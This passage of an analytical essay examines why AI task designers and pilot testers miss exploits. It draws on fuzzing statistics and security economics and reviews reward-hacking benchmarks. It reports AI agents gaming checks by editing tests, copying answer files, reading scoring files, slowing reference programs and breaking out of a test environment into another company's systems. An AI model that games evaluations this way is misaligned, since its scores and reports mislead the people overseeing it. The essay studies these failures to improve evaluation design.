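*K* may not be a fixed number either. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern deployed software always contains more vulnerabilities to find. If that were true of a task, *q*^*K* would be zero for any designer who could miss things. A short verifier in a restricted environment has much less room for gaps than an operating system, but *K* can still grow when somebody changes the task.

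On the searcher's side, repeated attempts by one system can be too similar. If every attempt is identical, 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. More realistically, a given model may or may not be able to find a route. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it can, and that if it can, each attempt finds the route 1% of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, as before, but 10,000 attempts now find the route only 10% of the time, because the model is otherwise unable to find it. Trying a different model would then help more than running the same one again.

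Measured rates have the same problem. METR, an evaluation organisation, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. That figure is an average over many tasks. If the rate were the same for every task, 100 runs on any one of them would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one hack. If o3 instead cheated almost every time on a few tasks and never on the rest, 100 runs on a typical task would produce none. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 did eventually reward-hack in every run that METR generated.

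When the searcher learns, the formula is wrong in the opposite direction and underestimates how quickly the searcher will find the route. Once a partial success earns a reward, later attempts concentrate near that partial success, so *p* rises.

### Paddy and Brian

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives an example in which a designer can't catch up with the searcher even by testing far more. The formulas so far suggest that testing as much as the searcher does would be enough.

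In Anderson's example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian's job is to stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000, which Anderson supposes has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

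With a million bugs, each turning up once in a billion hours, some bug turns up every 1,000 hours. The first year therefore goes like this:

| | Paddy | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Bugs found | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Share of all the bugs | 0.0001% | About 1% |

Brian has done 10,000 times as much work as Paddy, but there is only about a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug. Anderson's paper gives figures of 100,000 bugs for Brian and a 10% chance, which would require 100 million hours of testing. The rates he states produce the smaller numbers, which make his point stronger. At those rates, Brian would need about 69 years to find half of the bugs. After ten years, Paddy would have found about ten, and the chance that Brian had found all of them would be less than one in ten billion.

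Brian's first year of work removes 1% of the bugs and leaves Paddy with 99% of his original opportunities.

The example depends heavily on every bug being equally hard to find. In real software some bugs are much easier to find than others, so both men would tend to find the easy ones first, and Brian would find them long before Paddy. Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out this case in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. The probability that a bug survives *t* tests falls exponentially with *t*, at a rate that differs from bug to bug. When these probabilities are combined over a large system, the chance that the next test fails falls roughly as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, so doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate. That is slow progress, but much better than the 1% improvement Brian gets for his 10 million hours.

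This would solve Brian's problem if he and Paddy tested in the same way, but *k*/*t* describes only the kind of use that the tests sampled. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and that another tester who takes over the software often finds important bugs quite quickly. A team puts its effort into the parts of a program that it knows and expects people to use. Anderson's conclusion that different testers find different bugs is therefore better supported than his arithmetic, which reaches the same result by assuming that all bugs are equally hard to find.

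A task designer who tests mostly around the intended solution is in much the same position as that first team. Even after many tests, the designer would know little about what happens when a searcher tries a different approach.

Anderson considers three possibilities that could help Brian. Only 1% of the bugs might matter for security, but Paddy would then need just 100 volunteers to keep finding them at the same rate, still far less effort than the defence requires. A single fix might remove many bugs, as when a new compiler eliminates a whole class of errors. Or the part that has to be secure could be small enough for someone to find all its bugs.

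The last two are much more realistic for a task than they were for Windows. Moving the scoring to a machine that the solver can't reach blocks a whole class of routes without the designer listing them. A verifier can also be short enough for a person to read in full. Neither step helps when the measure itself is wrong, as with Sims's falling creatures, because the solver can exploit the flawed measure without tampering with the scoring.

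### Why each new discovery costs more

Searchers face a limit too. The best measurements of it come from fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to other software to try to make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then calculated what would have happened with more machines, assuming that twice as many machines would generate inputs twice as fast.

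Finding the same bugs in half the time took only twice as many machines. But finding each additional vulnerability in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, often roughly doubling it, rather than adding a fixed number.

Their explanation starts from the same formula. A fuzzer finds a bug with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where each bug has its own *p*, and the expected number of discoveries is the sum of these probabilities. A given bug is very unlikely to turn up until *n* gets close to 1/*p*, and almost certain to have turned up soon afterwards. Suppose each bug in a long series is ten times harder to find than the one before, with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. The expected number of discoveries is then about 1.7 after 100 attempts, 2.7 after 1,000 and 3.7 after 10,000, so each extra bug takes ten times as much searching as the last.

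This rule depends on difficulty being spread out in that way. Böhme and Falk note that it fails when all the bugs are equally likely or when only one exists. With one bug left, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance of success until that chance becomes large. A task with one remaining gap may be closer to this case, which is worse for the designer because extra attempts keep their full value for longer.

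The rising effort needed to find each new bug also limits the searcher less than it seems to, because a searcher that only needs to pass a task can stop at the first exploit. That exploit will usually be the easiest one still open, and if the designer has closed none, it will usually be the easiest of all.

The result is more encouraging for designers who search first. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who ran the same fuzzers on five million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. Even an attacker with 100 times Google's machines would find no more than five. So a defender who has already searched hard is fairly safe from an attacker who uses the same method with moderately more resources, which is almost the reverse of what happened to Brian.

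The phrase "the same method" matters because a better fuzzer, such as one that knows the format of valid inputs, can reduce the effort needed for a discovery by orders of magnitude, as security practitioners pointed out to Böhme and Falk when discussing the paper. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) makes a similar point with a mathematical model in which each discovery makes the next one harder, but less so for a more creative tester. In the model, simple fuzzers that alter inputs at random stop finding anything after a few months, while more inventive testers still find vulnerabilities ten years later, even if they work more slowly. A designer who has searched thoroughly with last year's AI model may therefore be well protected against that model but poorly protected against a cleverer one.

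### Estimating what remains unfound

The formula gives a first estimate of how much a designer learns from searching for an exploit and finding none. If an exploit had a 0.3% chance of appearing in each attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would all miss it about 5% of the time. So 1,000 clean attempts make a chance above 0.3% unlikely, but don't rule out smaller ones. By the same standard, five clean attempts, a typical number for a small pilot, don't rule out an exploit that would appear in 45% of attempts.

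A better estimate is possible when attempts keep turning up new things. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows the method from ecologists, who use the species they have seen to estimate how many they haven't. If many species have turned up exactly once in a survey, the survey probably missed others that are similarly rare. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation is something new is about the number of things seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

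Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image-handling library. Here the "species" were the different paths an input could take through the program's code.

| Running time | Inputs tried | Paths seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 in ten million |

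AFL had caused no crashes after 12 hours or after 24, so a count of failures would have been zero both times, but the estimate fell by about a factor of nine between those two points. Since a new vulnerability would have to appear on a new path, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one.

A small chance per attempt can still add up. At a chance of 8 in ten million per input, another million inputs would have roughly an even chance of reaching a new path, and AFL could try that many in about a quarter of an hour.

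A designer could apply the same calculation to an agent. Suppose they sort 1,000 attempts by method and find four methods that each appear only once. The chance that the next attempt uses a new method is then about 0.4%, and another 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one. The designer would know that the agent still had ways of passing or failing that nobody had looked at, though not all of them would be exploits. The estimate is useless with only a handful of attempts, because a few similar attempts contain no rare methods to count.

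Böhme warns that all these statistics hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. A low estimate for one agent therefore gives no assurance about another agent, the same agent with different instructions, or an attacker who reads the verifier.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cruder measure based on money. A team could tell agents to cheat and treat the benchmark as effectively secure if the agents spend, for example, $10,000 without breaking it. The figure means most when an honest solution costs less than that, because solving the task is then cheaper than attacking the benchmark. But an agent asked to find a flaw in a well-tested cryptographic library may find it easier to break out of an ordinary test environment. The paper calls the budget a coarse proxy and not a guarantee. It has the same weakness as the Good-Turing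 estimate, since a different agent might succeed for much less.

### The designer can read the verifier

The main objection to this argument is that counting attempts ignores what each side knows. The designer can read the verifier's code, while the searcher often sees only the instructions and perhaps a score. One attempt by someone who knows exactly what the tests check may be worth thousands made without that knowledge.

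In a later essay, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson supposes that bugs are λ times harder to find without the source code, and mentions an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. A company might have dozens of insiders test with the source, then tens of thousands of outsiders test without it. He argues that even if λ were 100, the outsiders' total effort would soon be far greater than the insiders'.

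For the route that a blind attempt finds once in 1,000 tries, a λ of 5 would raise the designer's chance to 0.5% per attempt, so five attempts would find it about 2.5% of the time. With a λ of 100, five attempts would find it 41% of the time, still far below the searcher's 99.99% after 10,000 attempts.

This reply works less well for tasks than for operating systems. Anderson assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that they are independent, and that testers find them at random. Someone reading a 100-line test script doesn't search at random. They may see at once that the script never checks whether a sorted list is complete, which removes the need to search rather than just speeding it up. So the objection is partly right, and we need experiments to measure how much the source code helps.

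Zhong and colleagues provide one comparison from KernelBench, a benchmark in which solvers write fast programs, called kernels, for graphics processors. The verifier reports the speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the submitted program's. In Task 046, the solver has to speed up an operation that averages neighbouring values in a three-dimensional grid. The expected way to raise the speedup is to make the submitted program faster, but the ratio also rises if the reference program becomes slower. The verifier was designed on the false assumption that a submission couldn't affect the reference program.

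Attackers who couldn't see the verifier's source never used this gap in 49 attempts. Attackers who could see it used the gap twice, once for a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much reading the source helped. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many attempts the source-reading attackers made, so there is no success rate to compare with zero out of 49. Even if a route had a 6% chance of being found per attempt, 49 independent attempts would all miss it about 5% of the time. The two groups also worked under different conditions, because the source-reading attackers were part of a process that repaired the verifier after each exploit. That may have pushed them towards unusual ideas once the easy ones stopped working, while the blind attackers may have had easier exploits available and no reason to look further. Zhong and colleagues also say that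 the source wasn't strictly necessary, because an attacker could have reached the same idea by thinking about the speedup formula.

The repair process gives somewhat stronger evidence, because it compared attackers with and without the source under otherwise similar conditions. When each task's verifier was repaired separately, attackers without the source stopped finding new exploits after two rounds, and those with it stopped after eight. When tasks shared their repairs, attackers without the source stopped after five rounds, while those with it were still finding exploits after 14. The difference is large, but it comes from a single benchmark with one model as the attacker.

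Having the verifier's source code therefore seems to give a real advantage, and designers already have it. But they often don't try to cheat. The attackers who found the gap in task 046 were told to earn the reward without solving the problem, and they read the code for that purpose. Knowing the verifier raises *p*, the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds, but if a designer never tries to cheat, the number of attempts, *n*, is zero, and the designer has no chance of finding an exploit.

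Designers don't always have this advantage to themselves. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, and suggests that this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function in RE-Bench. Seeing the function would have made it easier to get around, and may also have prompted the model to try. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, or that the different software around the model may have mattered, so the factor of 43 doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

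## How evolution, reinforcement learning and language-model agents search

Two searchers can find different exploits in the same task after the same number of attempts. The chance that an attempt finds a particular route depends on how the searcher generates attempts and how the scores of earlier attempts affect what it tries next.

### Evolution: random changes to whatever scores well

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly makes random changes and scores the results, without any representation of what a sensible solution looks like. Krcah may have pictured creatures that crouch and spring, but that didn't influence which bodies his program generated.

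Each candidate differs only slightly from its parent, so evolution depends on small steps that already raise the score. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a copy. If neither change helps alone, both have to appear together, which takes about a million attempts on average. If one of them raises the score by itself, copies with that change survive and the second can appear later, so the whole exploit takes about 2,000 attempts. Evolution could easily reach Sims's falling creatures this way because every small increase in height added a little speed.

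Evolution therefore tests absurd candidates that a person would skip, but it misses some solutions that a person could find. It can't read the instructions, form a plan and carry out five steps that bring no benefit until the last one.

### Reinforcement learning: more of whatever earned a reward

A reinforcement learning system chooses its actions partly at random, and rewards then shift its choices towards whatever scored well. A rare method can quickly become common if it scores above average. If each round of training doubles the odds of such a method, one used in 1 attempt in 1,000 will make up about half of all attempts after ten rounds. In CoastRunners, the boat only had to hit the reappearing targets by chance now and then for training to make circling its usual behaviour.

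The same process also narrows the search. The system can't be rewarded for a method it never tries, and as one method takes over, it tries the others less. A system that keeps its boat in the lagoon all the time learns nothing about the rest of the course. The search is broadest at the beginning and tends to settle on an early method that earns a reward, which may be an exploit, a legitimate solution or a poor version of either.

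### Language-model agents: searching within one attempt

A language-model agent works in steps, so it can consider and discard many ideas in a single attempt. Counting attempts therefore understates how much it searches.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to pick out certain records from a 50 MB log. The intended method took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 model looked around the folder, found a file meant for the scoring software, and finished in two. The task relied on the agent using only the files its instructions mentioned. Random edits to a program would almost never have led to that file, but a person glancing at the folder could have found it immediately.

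These agents also start with broad knowledge of software, games and law from their training text, which probably includes many accounts of earlier exploits. Their tools can let them act outside what the designer thinks of as the task. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems to obtain answers, according to Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

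| Searcher | Where new attempts come from | What it tends to miss | Compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Random changes to high scorers | Routes whose early steps earn nothing | Looks elsewhere |
| Reinforcement learning | Variations on its current behaviour | Routes it never happens to try | Looks elsewhere at first, then narrows |
| Language-model agent | Reasoning, stored knowledge and what it finds in the environment | Routes unlike anything it has read or noticed | Looks in many of the same places, with wider knowledge |

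Reinforcement learning and language-model agents overlap in practice, because developers now train most leading language models with reinforcement learning. On a new task, an agent may repeat behavior that earned rewards on thousands of other tasks in training.

### Four ways of searching the same rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on the same problems, giving each method the same number of attempts. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model scores points under a set of regulations. Thirty-two settings used real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed their loopholes. Another 20 had planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 moved those planted loopholes into invented worlds.

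The model read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a strategy. A second model simulated the strategy's consequences and calculated its score. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. In most of the methods, each successful loophole led to a new rule against it, so the model had to find another way to score.

Independent sampling drew every strategy from an unchanged model without feedback. Repeated prompting also left the model unchanged but showed it the growing list of new rules. Population search used a language model to combine and alter earlier strategies, as in evolution but with informed changes instead of random ones. Reinforcement learning changed the model itself. The table gives the share of known loopholes each method found, with an overall figure calculated from the three sets.

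| Method | Real regulations (32) | Planted loopholes (20) | Invented worlds (20) | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% | 53% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 46% |
| Population search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 56% |

Reinforcement learning clearly led on the real regulations but not on the other two sets, and its overall lead over population search was about one percentage point. The search method mattered less than one might expect from the 61% figure alone.

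The most informative comparison is independent sampling, in which a fairly small, unchanged model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) with no feedback found more than half of the loopholes that regulators had to close. It may have read about many of them, since the researchers took the cases from news reports, forums and policy documents. That can't fully explain the results in the invented worlds, but the researchers based the loopholes planted there on recurring patterns from earlier literature, which the model may also have known.

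Repeated prompting did worst overall, even though the model could see a list of the loopholes already closed. Seeing this list may have kept the model returning to the same ideas, as seeing a known solution does with people, but the experiment didn't test this.

Two further results suggest that training changes where a model searches. When Liu and colleagues made the model's attempts less varied in three of the settings, the share of known loopholes it found fell from 70% to 57%. And a model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the sets containing them. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions, which inflates it. Still, it suggests that a system can get better at finding gaps in general, so it may start a new task having already practised on other designers' mistakes.

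### Does imitating people narrow the search?

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, so its typical attempt should resemble a person's. If designers mainly miss solutions that people rarely try, language models should surprise them less than evolution does.

A comparison of two DeepSeek models partly supports this. They share a design and initial training on text, but developers then trained DeepSeek-V3 mainly on example answers and DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. On Thaman's tasks, V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. So imitation may keep a model near the expected route until training with rewards leads it elsewhere. However, the models' later training also differed in other ways, and the rates measure which routes the models took, not which they considered.

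But people also write about cheating, and a model can imitate that. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave 13 agents machine-learning tasks in which the answers to a public test were in the workspace. A simulated user kept asking for a higher score on that test, while a hidden test measured real progress. The two most common exploits would have been obvious to any student who wanted to cheat. In 53% of the rounds that the researchers judged exploitative, the agent copied the answers, and in 47% it trained its model on them. In about 10% it tuned the model's settings on the test, and in about 14% it used some other exploit. Some rounds combined several methods.

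*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that some models cheat in more varied ways than others. It altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a solution could pass only by cheating. The cheats broke four assumptions: that the tests would stay as written, that comparisons would work normally, that a function would give the same answer to the same input, and that code that handled the tested cases would also handle others. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 broke each assumption in more than 14% of their successful cheats on one set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

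A programmer asked how to cheat might think of most of these exploits, but would be much less likely to think of Krcah's upside-down pole. This suggests that designers of agent tasks often miss routes that lie within ordinary human knowledge, perhaps because they picture a solver who wants to do the work.

The evidence is skewed towards familiar exploits, though, because researchers can count only those they know how to detect. Thaman notes that the benchmark's automatic rules may miss new strategies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise treats the cheating rates in its own evaluations as lower bounds. A study that looked only for copied answers and altered tests might miss an agent's odder exploits, such as slowing down the reference program in KernelBench.

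### Capability and exploitation

If finding an exploit takes skill, stronger models should exploit more often. Four benchmarks provide evidence on this. One of them, *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), plants clues that lead an agent towards material it should not use. The exploit rates from the four benchmarks aren't comparable, because each benchmark offers different opportunities to cheat and different chances of succeeding honestly.

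| Benchmark | Why an unintended route exists | Systems tested | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Tests contradict the instructions, so only cheating passes | 8 | GPT-5: 76% on one set of realistic software tasks, 2.9% on shorter problems |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Common weaknesses in test environments; honest solutions also work | 13 | 0% to 13.9% |
| AgentPressureBench, from *Chasing the Public Score* | Answers to the public test are in the workspace | 13 | 0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 97.1% for GPT-5.4 |
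| CheatBench | Planted clues point to forbidden material | 9 | 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 77.9% for Grok 4.7 |

Chen and colleagues give the strongest evidence for a link between how well an agent performs and how often it exploits the test. They ran 13 agents three times on each of 34 tasks, for up to 30 rounds per run and 1,326 runs in total. They counted 403 exploitative runs, although the paper's conclusion gives 462. They ranked the agents by performance on the hidden tests and by how often they exploited the public test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some agents copied the answers early, got a perfect public score and stopped improving, which lowered their rank on the hidden tests and probably weakened the correlation.

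But the 13 agents come from only four model families, so they are not independent cases. The Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely used exploits, while the GPT models did so in 61% of runs and the Claude models in 27%. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between developers and model generations, including how each developer trained its models.

In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, by contrast, how often models completed the tasks was barely correlated with how often they used an exploit, with a rank correlation of only about 0.06 across 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no recorded exploits, while OpenAI's o3 succeeded 87.9% of the time but exploited in 11.8% of runs. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

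Capability alone therefore doesn't predict how often a model exploits a task. It helps the model find an exploit, but something else influences whether the model uses it.

### Finding a route and using it

Suppose an agent finds an exploit in a proportion *p* of its attempts and, when it finds the exploit, uses it with probability *u*. The exploit then appears in *p* × *u* of its attempts. An agent that finds the exploit 90% of the time and uses it in 1% of those cases would have an exploit rate of 0.9%. An agent that finds it 1% of the time and uses it in 90% of those cases would have the same rate, even though the first agent finds the exploit 90 times as often.

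Trial runs can fail to reveal a gap that an agent often notices but rarely uses. If an agent notices a gap in half of its attempts and uses it in 1% of those, a designer who runs 100 attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no exploit, even though the agent would notice the gap about 50 times.

CheatBench records separately whether an agent found the planted clue and what it did next. Phan and colleagues compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three newer ones on matched examples from four tasks. The older models found fewer clues and acted less often on those they did find. The newer models therefore seem both better at finding routes and more likely to use them, though two older models are a small basis for generalising. Cheating rates also varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 cheated in 95% of attempts to work out where a photograph was taken, but in only 5% of attempts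 to design a protein.

Changes in wording show how much *u* can vary while the task stays the same:

| Change to the instructions | Agent | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter prompt to stop and report faulty tests (ImpossibleBench) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| A ban on using the public answers (Chen and colleagues) | Four agents, 12 runs | 100% | 8.3% |
| "Don't cheat!" (CheatBench) | GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
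| "Don't cheat!" (CheatBench) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |

None of these changes closed a route, though they may have made some agents explore less. Forbidding an agent to use the answers in its workspace doesn't remove its information that they are there. The results also show that instructions aren't a dependable barrier. When Phan and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, its rate rose slightly, to 79.6%.

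An agent's stated intentions don't reliably predict its actions. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 found a colleague's submission after the task's checker had rejected seven of the model's protein designs. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the submission, and opened it in the next step.

Harder tasks also seem to raise the exploit rate. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding new exploits, and the median number of tool uses in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, a change too small to mean much alone, and o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. Agents may become more willing to take a shortcut when honest work is hard, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, similarly suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. But a longer task also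 gives an agent more time to find the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether *p* or *u* rose.

An agent can use an unintended route without recognising it as unintended, so it may honestly deny cheating when a designer asks. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. In Thaman's runs with visible reasoning, agents explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often on the grounds that the shortcut was more efficient.

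A flawed task can therefore have a low exploit rate because the agent holds back. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from 25 scenarios, with reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's rate shows that the scenarios had unintended routes, but a designer who had tried them only on GPT-6.2 Astra would have seen almost no sign of those routes.

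An agent that shows restraint on one set of tasks may not show it on another. GPT-6 Astra cheated in 47% of cases on CheatBench, but Gray Swan gives it a rate of at most 9.5%. Phan and colleagues point out that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned.

Exploitable loopholes also distort comparisons between models. NIST notes that they effectively penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions. If two equally skilled agents notice a loophole and only one uses it, that agent gets the higher score.

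Asking a model directly for gaps in the rules may not reveal them either. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked simply to score as many points as possible, and the second request still produced the loopholes.

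## Why cooperative pilot testers and human baselines miss exploits

Trial runs with an AI agent can fail to reveal an exploit because the agent may notice it and hold back. Many designers also ask people to try a task before release. Pilot testers show whether the task is clear and solvable, and human baselines measure how well or how quickly people do it, for comparison with AI systems. These people can also fail to reveal exploits, even though most of them have never seen the reference solution and so shouldn't be fixated on it. METR, which has paid for hundreds of human baselines, knew in June 2025 of only one person who had exploited its tasks the way AI agents did.

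### What a pilot run can establish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses METR's human baselines, more than 800 attempts by skilled people totalling 2,529 hours, to rate tasks by how long a person needs. An AI model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. Thomas Kwa put the cost of the baselines at over $150,000 in a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025).

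A successful attempt proves that someone can solve the task from its instructions, so Kwa and colleagues had a person complete every task at least once. The time taken is a measure of difficulty. Watching people work also shows where the instructions slow them down. In a sample of 50 recordings, people on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

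None of this requires anyone to look for another way to pass. A successful pilot is one more positive test, because it shows only that the verifier accepts an attempt it should accept. When METR tried its tasks on people and AI agents, it also aimed to make the tasks robust to cheating, but OpenAI's o3 model still found gaps afterwards.

### Testers adopt the designer's goal

Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that volunteers want an experiment to succeed, so they try to be a "good subject" by working out what the experimenter hopes to find and helping to show it. When an experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, whereas similar people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them.

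Orne's team also tried to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. They gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions per sheet, and told them to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while the participants were still working. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They continued for several hours, and said afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

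Participants in the second version could have taken an easy shortcut by writing down any numbers they liked, since nobody was likely to check sums on torn-up paper. Orne doesn't mention anyone doing so, and removing the one-way screen the researchers watched through made little difference to participants' behavior. But these were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they illustrate cooperation without measuring how common it is.

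Later research found a weaker and less consistent effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that varied explicit cues about what the researchers expected. On average, the cues produced a small shift towards the expected result (*g* = 0.21). In a new study, the effect could plausibly range from a large shift in that direction (0.89) to a moderate shift the other way (−0.46).

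The wish to please the experimenter is therefore too weak to explain much by itself. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* distinguishes whether participants know the hypothesis, whether they want to comply with it, and what strategy they use to do so. Orne's volunteers had to guess the hypothesis, but a designer tells pilot testers outright that the aim is to see whether the task works. The obvious way for testers to help is to solve the task as the designer meant.

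Orne also thought that people who become fully aware of what an experimenter expects may make an extra effort to be honest. In a pilot, that would probably make testers more willing to report confusing instructions or a broken file, but it wouldn't give them a reason to cheat.

The role also affects what a tester considers part of the task. Someone who finds a file meant for the scoring software will probably assume it is there by mistake and leave it alone. They may not mention it either, since the designer asked about something else. The same person might act differently if the instructions said only to win. A player who has to beat a strong chess program and has access to the game's files could reasonably see editing those files as part of the puzzle.

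### Honesty when cheating pays

People also turn down some of the money they could make by lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) analysed 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, each person rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but they knew what a group of honest people would report on average.

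The average report was 0.234 on a scale where 0 is the average for honest people and 1 means that everyone claims the highest payment. If a die paid its number in dollars, honest people would earn $3.50 on average and people who always claimed a six would earn $6. A score of 0.234 corresponds to about $4.09, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They did so even when the most they could gain was $50, about 500 times the smallest stakes, and when they reported up to 50 times.

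Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. People over-reported less when the researchers could see the true result, even though the procedure protected participants' anonymity. They lied more when a high report was easier to believe. When the share of high-paying draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. A desire both to be honest and to look honest best explains all the results.

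Both findings are relevant to human baselines. METR records its baseliners' screens and audio, which should discourage cheating. A baseliner who did cheat would have reason to aim for a believable score and avoid the impossibly high scores that revealed that some AI agents had cheated.

Honesty can't be the whole explanation, though, because 0.234 is an average over people who may behave very differently. The same figure would result if 23% of people always claimed the maximum and everyone else told the truth. Ten testers drawn from that population would include at least one liar about 93% of the time. Misreporting a die roll also takes no effort or skill, whereas a tester has to find an exploit before using it. Using one may also not feel like lying if the tester thinks any method is allowed.

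### What METR paid people to do

METR offered its HCAST baseliners bonuses for completing a task and for doing so faster than other baseliners. The speed bonus gave them a motive to cheat, but they had better uses for their time than searching for a gap in the scoring. Kwa and colleagues write that the pay scheme encouraged contractors to make a quick guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

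Suppose a contractor is stuck and thinks two more hours with the scoring code would give a 10% chance of finding a gap. If a fresh task of the same length offers a 60% chance of the same bonus, moving on is worth six times as much. Moving on also avoids the risk that someone watching the recording will refuse to pay. An AI agent in an evaluation usually has no other task to move on to, so even a 10% chance is better than submitting nothing.

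Giving up seems to have had a large effect. METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human time horizon of about eight hours, but the method they use for AI models gave about 1.5 hours. They think this figure is artificially low because of the incentives. METR wanted serious attempts but paid for successes, and some contractors apparently maximised their earnings in a way METR hadn't intended, which is close to specification gaming of the pay scheme.

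Testers had different incentives on tasks without a successful baseline. abstractapplic contributed a task whose estimated length depended mainly on the hours their own playtester reported, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. abstractapplic is confident that neither exaggerated, but was uneasy about the arrangement. It gave the playtester no reason to look for a quick solution, since a two-minute exploit would have reduced what they both earned.

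### What a few clean runs can rule out

A small group of testers might not reveal an exploit even if they have no inhibitions about cheating. If each tester has a probability *f* of using a particular exploit, the chance that *n* testers all finish without using it is (1 − *f*)^*n*, the same formula that applies to a searcher's repeated attempts.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound is about 63% for three testers and 26% for ten.

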